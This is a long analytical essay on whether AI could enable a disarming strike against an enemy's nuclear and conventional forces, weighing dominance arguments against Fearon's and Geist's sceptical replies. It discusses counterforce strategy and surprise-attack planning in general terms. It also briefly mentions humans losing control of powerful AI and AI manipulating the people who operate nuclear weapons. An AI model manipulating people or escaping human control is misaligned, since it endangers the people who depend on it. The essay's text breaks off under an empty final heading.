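# AI and technology that could disable an enemy's missile and air attack: whether it is feasible and how states would respond

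## What it would take to remove an enemy's ability to strike

A disarming strike is an attack that aims to destroy an enemy's missiles, submarines and bombers before the enemy can use them. Strategists call it "splendid" if it destroys them all. No state has attempted one against a nuclear-armed enemy, and the usual explanation is that enough weapons would survive for a devastating reply. Some analysts think powerful AI could change this by helping a state find and destroy an enemy's weapons, cut the enemy's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever they fire. Other analysts think some weapons would always get through. Which view is right depends on what weapons states would strike with and how those weapons survive an attack.

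### The weapons and how they survive

The nine states with nuclear weapons held about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). About 4,012 of these were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. These are outside estimates, and they have become harder to check since the New START treaty expired in February 2026. Russia and the United States exchanged data on their forces under that treaty.

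Silo missiles sit in hardened underground tubes whose positions the enemy knows. They are protected by the strength of the tubes and by their number. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*, which argues for keeping such missiles, holds that only multiple high-yield warheads would reliably destroy a silo, so an attacker would have to use a nearly prohibitive share of its own force. This claim has some support, since aiming two warheads at each of the 400 American silo missiles would take 800, nearly half of what Russia has deployed. But one missile can carry several warheads, and Kristensen and Korda point out that a single attacking missile could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. The owner can also launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the attacking warheads land.

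Mobile launchers are trucks that carry, raise and fire a missile. They survive by moving and by hiding under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Russia and China rely on them. The United States has none. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours, which publishes long interviews on AI risk, that this is because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on its highways.

Missile submarines at sea are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely and distorts sound, and navies build these submarines to be quieter than the sea around them. Submarines in port have none of these advantages, so the number at sea matters more than the size of the fleet.

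Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground and survive mainly by taking off in time. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and arming them could take hours or days. Russia's silo and submarine missiles, by contrast, are ready to launch within minutes.

Conventional missiles and drones survive mostly because they are numerous, cheap and widely spread. Many of the missiles are dual-capable, meaning the same type can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Russia has fired several such types at Ukraine with conventional warheads, including the Kalibr cruise missile and the Iskander and Kinzhal ballistic missiles.

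### Who has what

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. It leaves out purely conventional missiles and drones, so it understates what a disabling technology would have to counter.

| State | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role | Usable warheads | Of these, deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400, all silos | 14 | 65 bombers, plus fighters | 3,700 | 1,770 |
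| Russia | 324 intercontinental, silo and mobile | 13 | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| China | 775, silo and mobile | 6 | 20 bombers | 620 | about 34 |
| France | none | 4 | 50 fighters | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | none | 4 | none | 225 | 120 |
| India | 88 | 3 | 48 | 190 | about 12 |
| Pakistan | 126 | none | 36 | 170 | none |
| Israel | 50 | 5, with cruise missiles | 50 | 90 | none |
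| North Korea | 150 or more | none in service | none listed | 60 | none |

The United States relies heavily on submarines, which carry about 970 of its deployed warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, puts the average load at 90 warheads a boat. Russia relies more on land-based missiles, with about 892 deployed warheads on its 324 intercontinental missiles. Of these missiles, 52 are older or heavier types in silos. The other 272 are from the Topol-M and Yars families, which Russia fields both in silos and on trucks.

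China's force is changing fastest. It has about 475 intercontinental launchers, more than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads, and it probably stores most of its warheads away from the missiles. Some of the launchers may also be empty. The table counts 320 silos for one missile type, while the US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. An attacker who could not tell which silos were full would have to aim at all of them.

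The smaller nuclear powers have fewer ways to hide their weapons. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear force, with one at sea at any given time. Pakistan and North Korea have no missile submarines in service.

### Deterrence by retaliation

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act because acting would probably do it more harm than good. Between nuclear powers, that harm is retaliation. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that the threat of retaliation limits what one nuclear state can force on another. In Winter-Levy's example, the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot press Russia very hard on matters Russia considers vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. The outcome then depends less on which side is stronger than on which is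 willing to take more risk.

A state's second-strike force is the weapons it expects to have left, and be able to fire, after an enemy has attacked first. The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to how much of it would survive. Britain and Pakistan have similar stockpiles, with 225 warheads and 170 respectively. An attacker that destroyed every British weapon it could locate on land or in port would still face one submarine with about 40 warheads. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from their launchers and has nothing at sea, so its reply would depend on the attacker missing some of the stores, launchers and aircraft on its territory. Kristensen and Korda think the wish for a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason nuclear states keep modernising their forces.

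### Three routes to disabling an enemy

Lalwani set out three ways to remove an enemy's second-strike capability. A state could destroy the weapons before launch, which would require knowing where every submarine and mobile launcher was at the same moment. It could disable the enemy's command system, the sensors, people and communications that leaders use to learn of an attack and order retaliation. Or it could build defences good enough to intercept the retaliatory strike in flight.

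Each route has a weakness that another partly covers, so planners would combine them. A first strike will probably miss some weapons. Cutting communications leaves the missiles intact, and the orders may get through later. Defences can cope with a few warheads much more easily than with hundreds. Suppose, using invented rates, that a first strike destroys 90 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, leaving about 180. If disruption of the command system keeps half of these from being fired, and interceptors stop 80 per cent of the rest, about 18 warheads arrive. A first strike alone would have to destroy 99 per cent of the force to get the same result.

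Eighteen warheads would still cause a catastrophe. The smallest warheads on Russia's long-range missiles yield about 100 kilotons, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A state that can reduce retaliation to eighteen warheads has achieved damage limitation (less retaliation than it would otherwise suffer), but it has not disarmed its enemy. The calculation also assumes that the three routes are independent, and they may not be. If Russia detected the attack early and fired everything it could, the interceptors would face many hundreds of warheads instead of the 90 the plan allowed for.

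### AI as operator and AI as inventor

AI could help with any of the three routes in two distinct ways, and arguments about feasibility often conflate them.

AI's more familiar role is to run the sensors and weapons a state already has more effectively. Winter-Levy described software that looks for submarines by combining data from sonar, magnetic detectors that pick up the disturbance a steel hull makes, and satellite radar that might show a faint wake. AI might also break into the networks a navy uses to communicate with its own submarines. The equipment limits what AI can do in this role, because no analysis can recover a signal that no sensor recorded. Winter-Levy also doubts that any state could deploy enough underwater drones to cover even part of the ocean, given their short endurance.

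Using AI for invention bears on that doubt. If AI speeds up research and production, a state might build a better sensor, or build existing types of drone cheaply enough to cover an ocean. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what would follow if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went to sea, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected for the end of that boat's life. The paper does not present this as a forecast. Faster research could also show sooner that no better sensor is possible. Even with a working design, a state would still have to build a fleet of the machines and deploy it in the right waters.

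Publicly known AI capabilities in 2026 were more modest. As an operator, AI was already changing warfare through specialised models for uses such as image recognition and the last stage of targeting. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI in nuclear command systems does support jobs: predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. Secrecy makes this hard to confirm. As an inventor, AI could use general models to write software, solve some advanced mathematical problems and forecast world events about as well as experts. Pruet and colleagues nonetheless said it was unresolved when and how AI would speed up militarily important science. They work for a company that sells these models, so one would not expect them to understate what the models can do.

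### The wonder-weapon problem

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, published a paper on five security problems that would be raised by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks. The first is the wonder weapon, a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a US Senate subcommittee an example from computer warfare that March. An AI might become so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that its owner could make a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not strike back with a cyberattack of its own. Mitre expected such a weapon to upset military balances, spread to others and speed up the race for AI. No such tool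 yet existed, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave that June.

A technology that disabled missiles and aircraft would be a bigger development than Mitre's example, and it is less clear that it could appear suddenly. Software can go from laboratory to use in days, but sensors, drones and interceptors need factories and launch sites, which a rival may see being built. Mitre treats slower change as a separate problem, which he calls a systemic shift. One of his examples is the balance between "hiders versus finders". He reads history as suggesting that adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. The speed of the change matters because a rival that watched the finders gain over ten years could build quieter submarines and better decoys, but would not have time to if it learned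 of their advantage only in the week of the attack.

### Losing a deterrent and losing an air force

An attack on a state's nuclear deterrent has to be almost perfect, because one missed submarine can carry dozens of warheads. If it succeeds, the state loses what kept stronger states from dictating to it. An attack on conventional forces can gain a great deal without destroying all of them, since an enemy that has lost four-fifths of its missiles and aircraft is in serious trouble in a war. A technology that falls well short of a splendid strike could therefore still decide a conventional war. For the many states without nuclear weapons, only the loss of conventional forces is at issue.

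In practice, it is hard to attack an enemy's conventional missiles without also attacking its nuclear ones. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a dual-capable missile, and Kristensen and Korda assign a nuclear role to a third of them. An attacker hunting the roughly 200 conventional launchers would also destroy part of China's nuclear force, whether or not it meant to. Russia's published 2024 doctrine, as Kristensen and colleagues summarise it, allows for nuclear use if an enemy's actions against critical state or military facilities would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The doctrine does not limit those actions to nuclear attacks.

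One recent case points the other way. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. But those strikes fell far short of an attempt to disarm Pakistan, so they are weak evidence of how a state would react to such an attempt.

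## The case that a large lead in AI could disarm a rival

People who think a disarming strike could succeed mostly start from a lead in AI, not from a particular weapon. They expect a state that is far enough ahead to build many new sensors and weapons at once, before its rival can respond. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine. In its strongest form the argument has three premises:

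1. AI will do most of the intellectual work in military research, so the state with the best AI will get through decades of research in years.
2. Scientists already understand most of the systems a disarming strike needs, but no state could afford them in the numbers required. Automated design and production will make them cheap.
3. The leader will improve its systems faster than the rival can find countermeasures.

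If all three hold, a large enough lead in AI would let a state destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons and intercept the rest.

The lead also has to last. Amadori and colleagues write that people usually expect it to because, once AI systems do most AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and even a small gap widens until nobody can close it. The leading state must also stay in control of its own AI. Some people agree about the pace of progress but expect humans to lose control of the AI it produces, a view that Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine.

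### What a lead would be worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the boldest version of the argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, and 292 of its troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

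The upper end of that range is consistent with military research running about ten times faster, the rate in the thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues. At that rate, a three-year lead is worth thirty years of progress at the old pace, but a six-month lead is worth only five. Yet Aschenbrenner also writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. His claim depends on AI going from roughly human level to far beyond it within those months, so that the leader could win with little new hardware, for example by shutting down the rival's forces through hacking.

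Aschenbrenner extends this argument to nuclear deterrents. He says better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and huge numbers of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines to sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. The interceptor claim depends on robots multiplying factories very quickly, which does not follow from fast research alone. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. The Gulf War is also weak evidence about nuclear deterrence, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition could miss some Iraqi tanks and still win.

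*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. The paper's suggested weapons for this include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices, and better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals at its mercy. For this, the paper lists a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, a missile defence that stops any retaliation, and a "fog of war machine" that would confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions.

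They do not estimate how likely any of these weapons is. They take the list seriously because they think superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so its owner would not have to bet on one weapon in advance. They also expect rivals to see the danger and threaten to sabotage the AI projects creating it.

### Pimpale's six requirements

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, has made a much more detailed engineering case and assumes less powerful AI than Aschenbrenner does. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a scenario set between 2032 and 2038 in which AI handles most programming and routine office work, helps with engineering design and works around the clock, but is not necessarily superintelligent. In this scenario, only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike. Russia has no significant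 AI industry and appears only as a target.

A shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), sets out six things the attacker must achieve at the same time.

| Requirement | What has made it hard | What Pimpale thinks AI-led research could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the rival launching on warning | Silo missiles can leave before the attacking warheads land | Cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning; faster-arriving missiles |
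| Find and destroy missile submarines | The attacker must track them all and sink them within minutes | Radar and laser satellites to find them; underwater drones to follow them |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They move and hide once on alert | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy all silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | More accurate missiles |
| Intercept whatever survives | An interceptor costs more than the missile it stops | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
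| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout could kill tens of millions | Accurate, low-yield warheads that cause little fallout |

The nuclear taboo is the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale estimates that an attack with very accurate low-yield warheads might kill tens of thousands of people, which he considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start. The estimate assumes that the attacker spares the capital and that no retaliatory strike gets through.

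### Cost and physics

Pimpale argues that deterrence has survived because meeting the six requirements cost too much, not because it was physically impossible. He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of countering a weapon with the cost of adding one. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as its rival to keep up. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still cost $1 million, the defender could counter each new missile for a tenth of what the rival spent on it.

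In that example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. But the article's forecast is that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only reduce the interceptor's cost to that of the missile.

Even the tenfold fall is hard to justify from his evidence, which comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales take 21 to 22 per cent, and the direct cost of what they sell takes 31 to 51 per cent. Research and administration are mostly desk work, but even if AI made both free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold fall, direct costs would also have to drop by two-thirds to four-fifths.

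Pimpale thinks direct costs could fall even without progress in robotics, because they include the pay of manufacturing and test engineers, and the price of bought-in parts also covers a lot of desk work. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is the cost of research and testing, spread over very few units. This is a good argument for small production runs, but a state ordering tens of thousands of interceptors would spread those costs thinly with or without AI. The price would then depend more on materials, factory work and launches, where AI's effect is harder to predict.

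The claim that physics is no obstacle is more convincing for missile accuracy than for finding submarines. By Pimpale's account, radar satellites can pick up a submarine's wake only in certain conditions. Laser satellites would need clear weather and a submarine within 200 metres of the surface. He therefore relies on underwater drones to track a submarine after a satellite has found it.

### An attack in peacetime

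Pimpale thinks a disarming attack would be easiest "out of the blue" in peacetime. Mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port, so only the few submarines at sea are hidden. The attacker has to find those submarines and hit everything else before the rival can launch. Missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while he expects the rival's leaders to need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply. In a crisis, the attacker would lose much of this advantage because the rival would already have moved its launchers out of their garrisons and sent more submarines to sea.

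Pimpale builds on a 2006 study in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modeled a surprise American attack on Russian forces at low alert. They counted 799 targets, some of which needed several warheads, and calculated that the attack would take 2,890 warheads, far more than the 1,770 the United States now has deployed. Pimpale notes that more accurate missiles might reduce the number needed.

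Keeping the preparations secret would be another problem. Lieber and Press proposed getting extra submarines into position by keeping some at sea late while their replacements left on schedule. They also assumed that the United States could ready three-quarters of its bombers without alerting Russia. Pimpale doubts this because Russian satellites would see the activity. A leak during the months of preparation could put Russia on high alert and ruin the plan.

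### Building in secret or in the open

An attacker could hide its preparations until it struck. The rival would then have no time for countermeasures, and the attacker could use weapons it would not dare to reveal. Pimpale's example is a satellite that looks like a data centre but carries nuclear warheads, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty. However, one successful spy could expose the plan, and the attacker gains nothing unless it carries out a nuclear attack.

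The leading state could also build openly and let its rival see that it had no chance of surviving a nuclear war. The rival might then give in without fighting. But openness would give the rival time to prepare, and Pimpale accepts that keeping some ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than building a defence against retaliation.

Neither approach fits well with the rest of his scenario. He says missile defence makes the scheme viable, and his version includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which nobody could launch unnoticed. A rival that saw them go up would have good reason to keep more submarines at sea and its launchers on the move, and the attacker would then lose the peacetime conditions that made the strike easy. The attacker could present the interceptors as purely defensive, but the rival might not believe this.

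### Whether the rival could keep up

Pimpale answers that the leader would adapt faster, because its better AI would find a way around any countermeasure the rival devised. He estimates that a state could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, which would equal roughly six years of research at the old pace if research became ten times faster. He expects growing secrecy to widen the gap between countries, because researchers who change jobs now carry ideas from one company to another.

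The easier the countermeasures are, the faster the leader must work than its rival. If designing a decoy took a tenth of the work needed to see through it, the leader would have to work ten times as fast as its rival to stay level. Pimpale points out that AI can speed up a project only so far, because people still have to run the experiments. If experiments took up a fifth of a project's time, even infinitely fast AI could make the project only five times faster. Both fractions are invented, and the real ones probably differ a lot between, say, software and undersea sensors.

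Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that only a country with comparably powerful AI could defend itself against AI-built weapons. He is "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would protect a country from conquest by AI-controlled drones, because AI might find ways to detect and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or launch cyberattacks on the satellites that detect missile launches.

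Amodei then allows that perhaps none of this is feasible, but says the stakes are too high to take the risk. His essay is therefore better evidence that a well-informed person worries about a disarming strike than that one would work. He also raises a case in which the deterrent works but goes unused, because the attacker sends drones and bets that nobody will start a nuclear war over them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he believes AI of this kind will arrive within a year or two, though he writes that continued exponential progress "is not certain".

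*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing deterrents offer only temporary protection. Deterrence survived earlier weapons because they arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If the United States had possessed a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. The writer expects AI to bring changes of that size, but has little confidence in a first strike alone, because decoys and camouflage are cheap. The writer also thinks defences alone would cost too much and take too long, and finds a combination of the two more plausible.

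The same essay also describes how the leader could disarm a rival without attacking. It could make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war, while using AI to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was pointless. But nobody can predict which demand would provoke a war.

The writer thinks the outcome depends on the rival's own AI. The United States probably could not disarm China, which could build a better deterrent while its existing one still protected it. Russia has a large arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI, and might fall so far behind economically that it collapsed without a war, much as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. If this is right, the argument is weakest in the case of China, the rival Aschenbrenner has most in mind.

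Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, take Aschenbrenner's claim seriously without accepting it. They write that if he is right, the first state with artificial general intelligence would soon be the only nuclear power, and could demand tribute from other states or annex their territory. But they point out that nuclear weapons are simple devices by modern standards, and that physics limits what any sensor can detect through seawater. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to assume it can do anything. If deterrence survives, they expect that the loser of the AI race would give up influence and lose proxy wars abroad but could still defend its own territory.

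### Which premises are empirical

The premise about cost is the easiest to check. The United States is already pursuing space-based interceptors and plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, so prices will show whether AI is making such systems cheaper. Sensor capabilities and missile accuracy are also factual questions, but governments keep much of the information secret.

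The premise that AI speeds up military research is partly an empirical claim. AI's usefulness for software work is well established, but Pimpale describes its abilities in other kinds of engineering as much less mature. He calls it an open question whether AI can greatly speed up the design and production of military hardware on a vast scale.

The case depends on three guesses about AI that nobody has built: that the leader would outpace every countermeasure, that a small lead would keep growing, and that a state could control AI this powerful. The first is also a guess about what a rival could do with weaker AI of its own. Aschenbrenner's version relies on these guesses most. Pimpale's depends less on AI and more on budgets, factories and secrecy, so evidence could count against it sooner.

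## The case that some retaliation would always survive

The best-known defenders of the view that deterrence will last accept that AI may become extremely capable. They argue that a disarming strike requires near-certainty, which intelligence alone cannot provide. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He intends it to cover everything from current language models to superintelligence.

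Fearon uses "the nuclear revolution" to mean that a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI would undo this only if it made possible either a disarming strike or a close-to-perfect defence, and Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

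### Limits on any AI

Fearon objects that if people are free to assume AI can do anything physics allows, they can imagine a way around every safeguard. If a state disconnected its nuclear command network from the outside world, for example, they could suppose that the AI would brainwash the people who run it. Fearon admits he has no answer to mind control, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be among the world's five worst problems if AI could do that. For capabilities short of mind control, he suggests some limits.

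Physics is one limit on what AI can achieve. AI will not invent faster-than-light travel, for example. But physics rules out few of the technologies that matter here, since radar satellites and cheap interceptors are both physically possible.

Randomisation is more useful, because if a general chooses a direction of attack by flipping a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, at least until the order goes out. A mobile launcher's crew could pick its next hiding place the same way, and its past movements would not help an enemy predict where it will go. However, an enemy could still find the launcher by tracking it to the hiding place by satellite.

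Fearon also argues that predicting some outcomes, including the success of a disarming strike, would take far more information than anyone could collect. He compares it to predicting next week's lottery numbers. The comparison is loose because an attacker, unlike a lottery player, can improve its chances by watching its target for years, adding more weapons and waiting for a good day.

Finally, Fearon expects a delay between an AI's idea and a working force, because people will have to settle thousands of small questions about production and use, and they will disagree and hold back information. This objection is stronger against Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive, than against Pimpale, who allows two to five years.

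### Thousands of steps and no rehearsal

Fearon's main argument is about complexity. A disarming strike would have to destroy all of a rival's forces at about the same time, which involves thousands of tasks. Automating a task only replaces a person with hardware and software that can also fail. National air traffic control is complex too, but its operators run it every day and can correct what goes wrong. An attacker would get one attempt, with no realistic test beforehand. Fearon does not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

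A defender can test its countermeasures much more than an attacker can test its malware. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that trying out malware on a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of an attack. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, and the model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded secret. Lin (2025) points out in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that the defender knows its own forces and can run simulated attacks on them to see which countermeasures work.

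Training an AI to plan a disarming strike raises a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that nobody has a large dataset of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train warning systems on simulated attacks. They would have to do the same for an AI that planned strikes.

These arguments support a narrower claim than "some retaliation would always survive". Fearon sums up his argument by saying that AI probably could not give an attacker high confidence of success against a state with "well-postured" nuclear forces. A strike might still work even if nobody could have known beforehand that it would. And a state that keeps its submarines in port and its warheads in a few stores is not well-postured. Fearon goes further than his argument supports when he concludes, without qualification, that AI will not undo the nuclear revolution.

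### The arithmetic of 300 warheads

If a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, whether on the ground or in flight, the attacker should expect three to arrive. If the failures are independent, the chance that none arrives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 300, the attacker would need about a 99.983 per cent chance of stopping each one, which means failing about once in 5,850 attempts. It would need about 17,500 successful tests in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that its weapons were this reliable.

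If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the whole method fails and all 300 warheads arrive, perhaps because the sensors have been tracking decoys, the expected number rises to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 300, or about 33. In practice the attacker would face either about three warheads or 300. Even if the method stopped every warhead whenever it worked, the expected number would still be 30.

| Assumption | Expected arrivals | Chance that none arrives |
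|---|---|---|
| The attacker stops each warhead with an independent 99% chance | 3 | 5% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the whole method fails | 33 | 4% |
| The method stops all 300 warheads 99% of the time and otherwise stops none | 3 | 99% |

In the last row, the expected number is again three, but all the failures happen together, so the attacker nearly always escapes retaliation. Multiplying thousands of small risks as if they were independent can therefore make a strike look less likely to succeed than it is. The attacker most needs to know the chance that everything fails at once, and tests of individual weapons reveal little about that.

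### How much testing could achieve

Someone who thinks a disarming strike could work might reply that AI would make simulations and component tests good enough. A navy can practise against its own submarines, and if AI made interceptors cheap, a state could fire thousands at dummy warheads. Untested weapons have also worked before. The United States had never tested a complete uranium bomb before it dropped one on Hiroshima.

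This reply works well when failures are independent. In that case, three interceptors that each hit nine times in ten would all miss the same warhead only once in a thousand. Using separate methods also reduces the risk of total failure. If two methods could each stop the whole attack, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing completely, both would fail 1 per cent of the time.

Simulation helps much less with what the attacker does not know. If the rival has a secret store of warheads, every simulation that leaves it out will wrongly show success. The Hiroshima bomb is a poor precedent for the same reason. Its designers understood the physics and had tested the parts, and no enemy was trying to make it fail. They also risked losing only a bomb, while an attacker whose disarming strike failed could lose its cities.

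A better reply is that retaliation is untested too, since no state has ever had to fire its missiles after a nuclear attack. But the retaliating state needs much less to go right. If 20 missiles survive and each has an even chance of reaching its target, the chance that all 20 fail is about one in a million. This also assumes that the missiles fail independently. An attack on the command system could stop all 20 at once by preventing the order to fire from arriving, which ordinary missile failures are very unlikely to do.

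Relying on the attacker's doubts is also risky, because its leaders may not have any. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people overestimate it and become less likely to look for errors. A leader in this position might order a strike that fails, in which case the rival's weapons would have survived without deterring the attack.

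Fearon suggests that cyberattacks might make leaders more cautious, because a state could not rule out that an enemy had already penetrated its systems. He thinks this might make war slightly less likely, provided both sides had similar abilities.

### Whether any computer could work out where everything is

In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist of RAND makes the stronger claim that predictions that militaries will be able to track and target almost anything keep failing for reasons that better computers will not remove. In 1996, for example, the head of the US Air Force predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Lin, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the book, explains two of Geist's reasons.

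Sensor data may be unreliable because a sensor is faulty or an enemy is feeding it false signals. An analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing to decide which reports to ignore, but the evidence for that theory could also be unreliable. If the theory is wrong, more data may not help.

The second is computational complexity, or how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. More readings rule out some of these arrangements but also give the computer more data to reconcile, and Geist argues that this work grows faster than anyone can add computing power.

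In a simplified example, each radar contact is either a launcher or a decoy. With 30 contacts there are about a billion combinations, and with 60 there are about a billion billion. A computer that checked them one by one would have to be a billion times faster to handle the extra 30 contacts in the same time. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues more generally that even exponential improvements in computers are not enough to solve some problems.

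But a sensible program would not check every combination. If it could judge each contact separately, 60 contacts would take only twice as much work as 30. The problem is harder when the answers depend on one another, for example when two sightings an hour apart might be the same launcher or two different ones.

Lin says Geist's result applies only to the worst possible battlefield. A computer might cope well with the battlefields that occur in practice, or find an approximate answer with much less work. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects more broadly that complexity theory is mainly about fully general solutions as problems grow without limit, and so sets no practical bound on AI. For example, a navy hunting Russia's 13 missile submarines does not need a method that works for any number of submarines. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from complexity leave out extra resources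 and the large gains that can come from being slightly more intelligent than an opponent.

Geist's side has two good answers. First, an approximate picture may be enough to win a conventional battle, but a picture that is almost right can still miss a submarine. Second, the rival will try to make the problem as hard as possible, for example by adding decoys, and Lalwani cites Geist's suggestion that AI could help a state plan its deceptions. Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* singles out the idea of "fog-of-war machines". Hendrycks and colleagues list a similar machine among the weapons that might give one state a monopoly of power, but Geist argues that deception helps the state that is hiding.

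The theorems do not show that any actual navy or missile force can create a worst case. Many also assume that some problems are slow to solve even though their answers are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Geist and Alvin Moon, proposes a wider framework that, according to Fearon, covers limits set by physics as well as by computational complexity. These limits apply however intelligent an AI is, so they are a good answer to the claim that superintelligence could solve every problem. But they do not by themselves show that it could not find a particular country's weapons. Winter-Levy agrees with Geist that a disarming strike would be extremely hard, but said he was not sure he would go as far as calling the task intractable.

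### Delivery without missiles

Fearon points out that even if AI solved missile defence completely, a rival could still smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes, and hide them in its cities before any war. It could also release underwater drones near ports from submarines or merchant ships. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

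Ukraine hid drones inside Russia and used them to attack airfields, which shows that a state can smuggle weapons deep into an enemy's territory. Doing this with nuclear weapons would be much riskier. The state would have to trust small teams with the devices, and the discovery of one could start the war it was meant to prevent. The state would also have to prepare before it was attacked and let its enemy know that it had some such option, because the weapons could not deter an enemy that didn't suspect they existed. Hidden bombs make a perfect defence less valuable, but they are a poor replacement for missiles already on patrol.

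### How many weapons must survive

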